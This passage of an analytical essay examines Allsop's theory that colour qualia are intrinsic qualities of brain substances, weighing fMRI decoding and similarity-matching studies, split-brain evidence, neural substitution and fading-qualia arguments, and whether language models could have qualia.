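In Santostasi's example, subject 1359's response to red lands among the greens. A decoder trained on 1359 alone would have learned to label that response "red", but here it stands out because all the subjects share one map. Santostasi would first recheck the equipment, then investigate how this person's brain differs. He admitted that scientists usually discard such outliers because they care more about averages.

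He also wanted to stimulate the regions, since a correlation doesn't show that a region causes anything. He based this on his own sleep research, in which slow brain waves correlated with better memory the next morning. To test whether the waves helped cause the better memory, his group altered them with short bursts of pink noise timed to each sleeper's brain waves.

This design is good for finding people like 1359 but less good for determining what they experience. If half of the 1,000 subjects had inverted qualia, and the inversion affected these regions, each screen would produce two clusters, and the researchers would learn that people differ but not which cluster is redness.

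A small study has since tried something similar. *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture Are Region Specific* (Bannert and Bartels, 2025) used fMRI to compare colour responses across brains. Fifteen people with normal colour vision viewed three colours at two levels of brightness (Technology Networks, *Do we all see red the same way*). The colours were reds, greens and yellows, and the researchers used the recorded responses as benchmarks to predict which colour a person was looking at from brain activity alone (Science News, *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*). They found that each visual area has its own spatial map for each colour, and that these maps are consistent from person to person (Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, *The colors we perceive follow consistent brain codes in all humans*).

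The result counts against Zaiboc's expectation that every brain would need a separate calibration, at least for a few colours under laboratory conditions. It also shows that decoding research need not be qualia blind in Allsop's sense, because a common map could in principle reveal a person whose responses to red and green were swapped. But 15 people are too few to find a rare condition. fMRI also averages the activity of a great many neurons across millimetres of tissue, so A and B could have the same large-scale map and still differ in whatever gives colours their quality. Bannert said, "We can't say that one person's red looks the same as another person's red."

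### Matching colours without their names

Another way to compare people is to ask them how similar pairs of colours look. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) collected such judgements online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported being colour blind and took a test to confirm it. The 93 colours made 4,371 possible pairs, including each colour paired with itself. Each participant judged at most 162 pairs, too few to reconstruct one person's colour space, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time.

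For each group this gave a table of distances, in which colours that look alike are close together. The researchers then removed the colour labels and had a computer match one group's 93 points to the other's using only the distances within each group. A good match pairs two colours that are far apart in one group with two that are equally far apart in the other. If $D_{ij}$ is the distance between colours $i$ and $j$ in the first group, $D'_{kl}$ is the distance between $k$ and $l$ in the second, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the weight given to matching $i$ with $k$, the method looks for the matching that makes this sum small:

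$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij}-D'_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

The sum does not favour matching red with red. The researchers restored the labels only afterwards, to see how often the computer had paired a colour with itself. They repeated the comparison with 20 random pairs of groups.

| Groups compared | Same colour is the best match | Same colour is among the best five |
|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
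| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The match between typical and colour-blind groups probably failed because reds and greens lie close together for the colour-blind groups and far apart for the typical ones. An ordinary correlation would have understated this difference. In one such pair, the two tables of distances correlated at 0.66, although the matching was no better than chance.

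The method could detect some inversions that ordinary colour naming misses. If a person's reds and greens were exchanged, and the relations among colours are not perfectly symmetrical, the computer should match that person's red with other people's green. The label-free matching succeeded, which suggests that these relations are asymmetrical enough for this to work. But the study compared groups, and averaging would hide a few inverted people in a group of 128. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that testing one person would take more than 4,000 judgements, and they plan to collect them.

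Even a perfect match, like the matches to olo, would not rule out different qualities with the same relations among them. Kawakita and colleagues accept this and treat matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for sameness of experience. They point out that large language models can also produce a colour structure that matches the human one, but do not conclude that the models have human qualia. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen made a similar point about language models when he criticised the idea that shared structure shows that people share colour experiences.

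Stuart LaForge told Allsop about the study in June 2025. LaForge (2025), in *Quantitative Qualia and the Science of Redness*, thought that such methods might let an AI recognise and use colours without anyone programming in a definition of red. Whether an AI can truly see a colour would then be the same question as whether a language model understands what it is saying. Allsop replied that a system with only words can discover and model colour qualities, but can't know what the words represent unless it has experienced such qualities.

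That reply fits Allsop's theory, but it means similarity judgements cannot supply his dictionary. They describe how redness relates to other qualities, whereas he wants to know which brain process has it.

Similarities between colour experiences can still help Allsop decide where to look for redness. In *Quality space computations for consciousness* (2024), Fleming and Shea note that researchers can decode colour from two areas of the visual cortex, V1 and V4, but that similarities between patterns of activity match the similarities people experience only in V4. This suggests that V4, but not V1, is part of the basis of colour experience. Someone who thinks redness has an intrinsic quality can accept this inference, since it does not require that a colour consist only of its relations to other colours. Fleming and Shea also describe a stronger view, on which the character of each experience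 depends on the whole range of experiences a creature could have. If that view is correct, no process has redness by itself, and searching for it one elemental process at a time would fail.

### Would one theory be left?

Canonizer sorts its participants into camps, each with a statement of a theory, and Allsop says that the competing camps make different falsifiable predictions about qualia. He expects that once experimenters show which description of the brain is a description of redness, they will have refuted every camp but one, and supporters of the refuted camps will be "compelled" to join "THE ONE". In the 2010 paper, which he had finished in 2001, Allsop guessed that most people would settle in one camp within 10 or 20 years.

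An experiment could refute a camp that predicted the wrong process. But suppose that redness always accompanies a particular activity in V4. A physicalist can say that the activity is redness. A property dualist, who holds that brains have non-physical properties as well as physical ones, can say that a law of nature links the two. Someone who denies that intrinsic qualities exist can say that the activity explains why people believe in them. These theories predict the same scanner results, so the experiment would leave at least three camps unrefuted.

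In 2023 Canonizer's survey on theories of consciousness had 69 participants, and Allsop reported that more than 43 of them, or 63 per cent, supported his Representational Qualia Theory. He took this as a sign of emerging consensus but noted that the sample was small. His count of supporters included those of camps filed under his own, one of which was named after Dennett.

That placement is hard to accept because, according to Allsop, supporters of Representational Qualia Theory all define consciousness as "computationally bound elemental intrinsic qualities like redness and greenness", and Dennett spent much of his career arguing that there are no such intrinsic qualities. The camp grew out of an open letter to Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish, which Allsop posted to extropy-chat in *Currently leading "qualia" camp attacking Dennett's "mistake"* (2012). In a follow-up on the PhilPapers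 forum, Allsop wrote that Dennett had responded and now agreed with the significant doctrines of the theory. But he conceded in the same message that Dennett thought it best to ignore or "quine" qualia and had not yet addressed the issue the letter raised. In a 2023 article, Allsop cites a personal communication from Dennett and says that supporters of the Dennett camp chose its position. Their choice shows how they read Dennett, but it is weak evidence that he accepted the definition.

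The survey's participants also selected themselves, so the 63 per cent doesn't estimate what philosophers or neuroscientists in general believe, let alone show whether the theory is true. Allsop compares the camps to a "dynamic petition" and hopes enough signatures will persuade experimenters to look for redness.

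## Computational binding and the neural substitution objection

Allsop holds that a quality must be joined with others before anyone experiences it, and he calls this joining computational binding. His theory depends heavily on binding, which is supposed to distinguish a brain from a computer and let a person notice when one quality has replaced another.

### Registers and scenes

An ordinary processor keeps the values it is working on in a few registers, and its logic gates compare or combine them a couple at a time. To judge whether a strawberry is ripe, it goes through the image pixel by pixel. Allsop counts this as binding too, although the processor binds only abstract representations. He says that processors have few registers because binding through logic gates takes a lot of hardware, and that their speed makes up for the shortage.

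Allsop claims that a brain works directly on redness and greenness, and on the whole scene at once. We know how each spot of colour compares with the others, where it is, which object it belongs to and what that object is called. Unbound knowledge, such as a memory nobody is recalling, is subconscious, which is why his definition of consciousness requires "computationally bound" qualities. The pile of glutamate in his three-colour world has redness, but nobody experiences it because nothing binds it.

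The contrast combines two differences that can occur separately, how many values a system handles at once and whether those values are qualities. A graphics processor performs thousands of operations at once, but that alone is no reason to think it sees red. Resch (2022) made a related point in *Is Artificial Life Conscious?*, that serial processors and brains both spread a computation out, the former over time and the latter over space. In August 2025, in a discussion Allsop had started about ChatGPT, Papaioannou added that a self-driving car combines data from cameras, lidar and sonar without a special binding circuit.

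Allsop can reply that combining data is different from experiencing it together. But then he needs to explain what else the brain does, and so far he has only suggested possible mechanisms. In the exchange with Resch he proposed standing waves in the electromagnetic fields of neural tissue, which might bind every pixel to every other with less hardware. In 2023 he wrote only that "some mechanism in the brain" must do the unifying. By 2025 he was considering quantum entanglement, perhaps in microtubules (protein filaments inside cells). He has not explained how any of these would turn two qualities into one experience.

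### What happens when surgeons cut the corpus callosum

Each hemisphere has knowledge of half the visual scene, and Allsop says the corpus callosum binds the halves together. Surgeons sometimes cut it to control severe epilepsy, so there is evidence about what happens without it.

In experiments by Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga, split-brain patients could name a picture shown on the right but not one shown on the left, although their left hand could pick out the matching object. Allsop would expect roughly this result if each hemisphere had its own half of the scene and the two halves were not bound together.

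Yair Pinto and colleagues complicated this picture in 2017. Their two split-brain patients could report what appeared anywhere in the visual field, aloud or with either hand, but could not tell whether a shape on the left matched one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery had divided perception without creating two conscious perceivers. Other researchers suspected that the hemispheres were cueing each other, or that each could control both hands, so the question remains open. If Pinto and colleagues are right, Allsop has conflated comparing colours across the midline, which needs the corpus callosum, with being a single subject, which may not.

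Surgeons sometimes leave the back of the corpus callosum uncut, and these patients can usually still compare what they see on the two sides. This confirms that the corpus callosum matters for integration. Allsop also claims that it must do more than pass signals, because communication alone could not let one hemisphere directly apprehend a colour in the other. Split-brain studies don't support this further claim, because cutting the fibres would stop patients comparing colours even if the fibres only passed signals.

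### The binding neuron and the glycine swap

To make binding easier to think about, Allsop reduced it to a single cell in his three-colour world, where glutamate has redness and glycine has greenness. *Theoretical Breakthrough?* (Allsop, 2017) describes a "binding neuron" that receives two inputs and fires only when they differ in quality. Its firing could lead the person to say that the strawberry and the leaf look different.

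Papaioannou (2017), in *Do digital computers feel?*, had already proposed the case that this neuron was meant to address. A neurotransmitter crosses the gap between two neurons and fits into a receptor on the second. The receptor changes shape and opens channels, charged atoms flow through, and the change in voltage may make the second neuron fire. Glycine does not fit glutamate's receptors, so replacing only the transmitter would disrupt the signal. Papaioannou therefore also replaces the receptors with glycine receptors that open similar channels. The second neuron then fires exactly when it would have fired before.

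| Transmitters at the two synapses | Receptors at the first synapse | What Allsop's neuron should do | What Papaioannou expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glutamate and glycine | For glutamate | Fire, because redness differs from greenness | It fires |
| Glycine and glycine | Still for glutamate | Stay silent, because both inputs have greenness | The first signal fails, because glycine does not fit |
| Glycine and glycine | For glycine, opening similar channels | Stay silent, because both inputs have greenness | It fires as before, and the person still reports red |

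The last row is where they disagree. Papaioannou's reasoning does not depend on glycine, and he set it out in five steps:

1. The brain is a system made of parts.
2. Each part interacts with its neighbours.
3. If a different part interacts with those neighbours in the same way, the whole system will behave as before.
4. If the original part was essential for qualia, replacing it would change the qualia but leave the behaviour the same.
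5. Consider what it would mean for that to be true.

Behaviour here includes everything the person says when comparing the present with the past. So if step 4 described a real possibility, strawberries could turn from red to green in someone's experience while she insisted that they looked the same as always. Papaioannou finds this absurd and concludes that no particular substance is necessary for redness.

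The philosopher David Chalmers illustrated the absurdity with a thought experiment in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), which Resch put to Allsop in 2022. Suppose that a silicon circuit does the same job as one of your neural circuits but gives its owner blue experiences where yours gives you red ones. A surgeon installs the silicon circuit in your head as a backup, with a switch. If someone keeps flipping the switch while you look at an apple, your experience "dances" between red and blue. But the two circuits affect the rest of your brain identically, so you show no surprise and do not pause or remark on the change. Chalmers takes this as a reason to reject the assumption that the circuits produce different experiences.

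### Does the swap remove the comparison?

Allsop replied that Papaioannou had removed the function at issue. The neuron is supposed to detect differences in quality, but after the swap it signals a difference even though both inputs are glycine, so in his view it is malfunctioning. He argued that any fair substitution must preserve the ability to compare qualities. He also proposed a control in which experimenters leave one three-part system unchanged, substitute parts in a second, and bind the two together so that someone could compare their qualities at every stage.

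He is right that a neuron firing in the last row is not detecting a chemical difference between its inputs. But an ordinary neuron wasn't detecting one before the swap either. It responded to the voltages its receptors produced, and those have not changed.

In March 2017, Papaioannou pressed this objection with a thought experiment about a scientist looking for a substitute for glutamate. The first molecule, G1, is too large and crosses the synapse too slowly. G2 crosses at the right speed but binds too weakly. G3 has the right speed and binding strength, so every neuron fires in the same sequence as before. Papaioannou asked what glutamate was doing that G3 isn't. He would not accept "redness" or "the binding system" as an answer, because he wanted to know what the scientist had failed to observe.

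Allsop insisted that if even one synapse received the wrong substance, the whole system would be "screaming". He conceded that a complete replacement, including the detectors, the comparison system and all memory of the old quality, could produce a person with inverted qualia who noticed nothing. His objection is therefore that a *partial* swap could not go unnoticed. But the binding neuron cannot detect the absence of redness unless redness affects some interaction. Allsop suggested that the two synapses might be physically or chemically coupled, so that the neuron could detect whether their contents matched, but this coupling would be another interaction that a proper substitute would have to reproduce.

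### The prediction that substitution will fail

By 2022 Allsop was giving a simpler answer, that nobody would ever carry out a successful substitution. In *The relevance of glutamate in color experience* (Allsop, 2022), he wrote that the argument requires assuming that neurons do only what logic gates do and that the substitution will succeed. He rejected both assumptions. He predicted that once someone replaced the first pixel of redness with anything else, the system would be able to report that the quality had changed.

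Rafal Smigrodzki, another member of the list, denied that the first assumption was needed. In a message that Papaioannou (2022) quoted in the same thread, Smigrodzki described an engineered brain with no digital parts. It would use D-glutamate, the mirror image of the L-glutamate in ordinary brains. Engineers would have to redesign the receptors, add an enzyme that turns one form into the other, and perhaps make other small changes. Smigrodzki thought that if part of this brain could replace part of an ordinary one without changing the pattern of neural activity or behaviour, it would prove that glutamate has nothing to do with qualia. Papaioannou extended the point to any black box that interacts with the brain as the original tissue did.

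The D-glutamate brain improves on the glycine swap because it is chemically much closer to something engineers could attempt. It also answers the complaint about logic gates. But "prove" is too strong, since the experiment would show only that neural activity and reports had stayed the same. Like Papaioannou and Chalmers, Smigrodzki still needs to infer unchanged qualia from unchanged reports.

Resch (2022) argued that all known physical laws are computable, so a computer with enough memory could in principle simulate anything a neuron does under those laws. If no computer could ever stand in for a neuron, as Allsop predicted, neurons must be using some unknown, uncomputable physics, which Resch thought was an extravagant assumption. He offered Allsop a choice between simple qualia with new physics and complicated qualia with known physics.

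A substitution could fail for more ordinary reasons. A simulation can predict when a neuron will release a chemical without releasing any, and a device that did everything a neuron does might be too large or too slow. Such a failure would not help Allsop much, because it would reflect the limits of engineering. Confirming his prediction would require the person to report a change even when the substitute matched every interaction that scientists could identify. That result would point to something neuroscience had missed.

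### What physics says about glutamate

A broader objection concerns what it could mean for glutamate to have a quality apart from its behaviour. Resch argued that physics describes how things behave and never what they are. On this view, glutamate and glycine differ only in how they react and relate to other things. Resch took this to show why functionalism is so powerful. Santostasi (2023), in *Symbol Grounding*, opened a message with Resch's passage later the same day and agreed with it.

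Santostasi applied it to the brain. Neurotransmitters carry a signal across the gap between neurons, and whatever happens there, the result is another train of electrical spikes for the next neuron to process. He thought antidepressants that raise serotonin levels were the best case for tying a mental state to a chemical, but he noted that several different drugs work, that they take a long time to do so, and that some patients get worse.

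Allsop answered that our senses show us only how things behave, but that Resch had left out our subjective access to some physics, which we have because we experience the qualities of our own brains. This position is coherent and compatible with Resch's premise. If physics does not describe what glutamate is, it does not rule out that glutamate is redness. The premise supports functionalism only with the further claim that there is nothing to a thing beyond what it does.

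But Allsop cannot stop there, because he also wants qualities to make a detectable difference. If glutamate behaves as it does because of its redness, as he proposes, then G3 might have the same relevant behaviour because of some other quality. A chemist could still tell the two molecules apart by their other physical properties, but the person in whose brain they were swapped could not.

### What Allsop would have to give up

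Suppose someone does make replacement parts that interact with the rest of the brain in the same way as the originals, and the person who receives them still says "red". If redness remains, the original substance was not necessary for it, and the claim that redness belongs to that substance is false. If redness is gone, the person's report is wrong even though she is sincere and attentive. Allsop could accept this, but he relies on such reports to calibrate a quale reader and to discover which process is redness.

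Allsop's view of the neural substitution objection has varied. In section 8 of the 2010 paper, he discussed the roboticist Hans Moravec's idea of a surgeon who replaces brain tissue with a software simulation. The patient can switch between the two, and the surgeon adjusts the software until the patient agrees that they feel nearly the same. Allsop wrote that if the same subjective qualities can exist in software regardless of the hardware it runs on, his theory "will be proved wrong".

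The 2010 test looks clear, but in July 2025 Allsop told Papaioannou that a successful substitution would prove only that "there can be no qualia in the substituted system". This is formally consistent with his 2010 statement, which concerns qualities rather than a system that merely reports them. But if both statements are true, nobody could observe the refuting result. Papaioannou posted a reply written by ChatGPT that called this position unfalsifiable, and he agreed with it. Allsop can keep the 2010 test only if he accepts the patient's verdict as evidence.

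If nobody can make such parts, the substitution argument's premise is false. Its conclusion would still hold as a conditional, that a brain with the same interactions *would* have the same qualia, but it would not apply to any system that could exist. Functionalists can fairly object that Allsop has not shown the parts to be impossible, though nobody has built them.

### Fading qualia and vague boundaries

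In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Andreas Mogensen shows that someone can accept that such parts are possible and still resist a related argument by Chalmers. Chalmers imagines Dave watching a loud, colourful basketball game while surgeons replace his neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. The result is Robot, who we suppose has no experiences. Dave's experience must then either vanish at a single replacement, which seems arbitrary, or fade gradually. If it fades, someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees only tepid pink where Dave saw bright red, but sincerely reports bright red. Chalmers finds both options implausible and concludes that Robot is conscious.

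Mogensen replies that it may be indeterminate whether Joe is conscious. If admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle gradually replace the bronze with gold, at some stage there is no fact about whether the statue is a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of someone else. Similarly, if an experience is a pattern of *brain* activity, it may become unclear whether the half-silicon pattern still counts as one. On this view, it is indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but he definitely has no other experience, such as a dim one that he mistakes for a vivid one.

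This works only if the pattern is holistic, meaning that its parts produce experiences only as parts of the whole. Mogensen assumes that it is, because otherwise surgeons could replace all the visual neurons first, and Joe would hear the crowd but see nothing, while still insisting that he saw the game.

The reply is good for a biological theory of consciousness, but Allsop would have trouble using it. In his theory, experience is made of elemental qualities, and he expects the person to notice when a single pixel changes. In Mogensen's scenario, nobody notices anything at any stage. The glycine swap is also more like dancing qualia than fading qualia, since it replaces one definite quality with another while the person stays conscious throughout. Vagueness about whether someone is conscious does not explain how she could miss a change from red to green.

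### Language models

Allsop is confident that large language models lack qualia, however well they talk about redness. In the 2025 discussion he said that their only relevant physical properties are the voltages in their processors, each standing for on or off, and that he couldn't imagine a voltage having a phenomenal quality. In his view, evolution or an engineer would also have to select particular qualities to represent particular information, and nobody has done this for language models.

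Papaioannou answered that people could be dismissed in the same way, as neurons that either fire or don't. The firing depends on complicated biochemistry, just as a computer's ones and zeros depend on complicated materials such as doped semiconductors. Papaioannou asked how Allsop, if he thinks a substance in the brain can be redness, knows that states of a computer's hardware are not qualia of some unfamiliar kind. For the sake of argument, Papaioannou supposed that a model might "taste" its tokens, the pieces of text it processes.

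Allsop's point about selection does not answer this. In his own three-colour world, glutamate has redness even in a pile on a table, where nobody has selected it to represent anything. A voltage could have an unselected quality in the same way. He needs to claim, as he went on to do, that nothing in the computer binds such qualities into one experience. But he has not said what binds qualities in a brain, so he cannot check whether a computer lacks it.

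Papaioannou's suggestion is also hard to reconcile with his own argument. Engineers can run the same language model on different hardware and get the same words. If qualia belonged to the hardware, they could change from one machine to the next without changing the model's words. He considers that kind of unreported change absurd in a human brain. His question is therefore best read as a challenge to Allsop's theory. A functionalist would look for a model's qualia, if it has any, in how it processes information.
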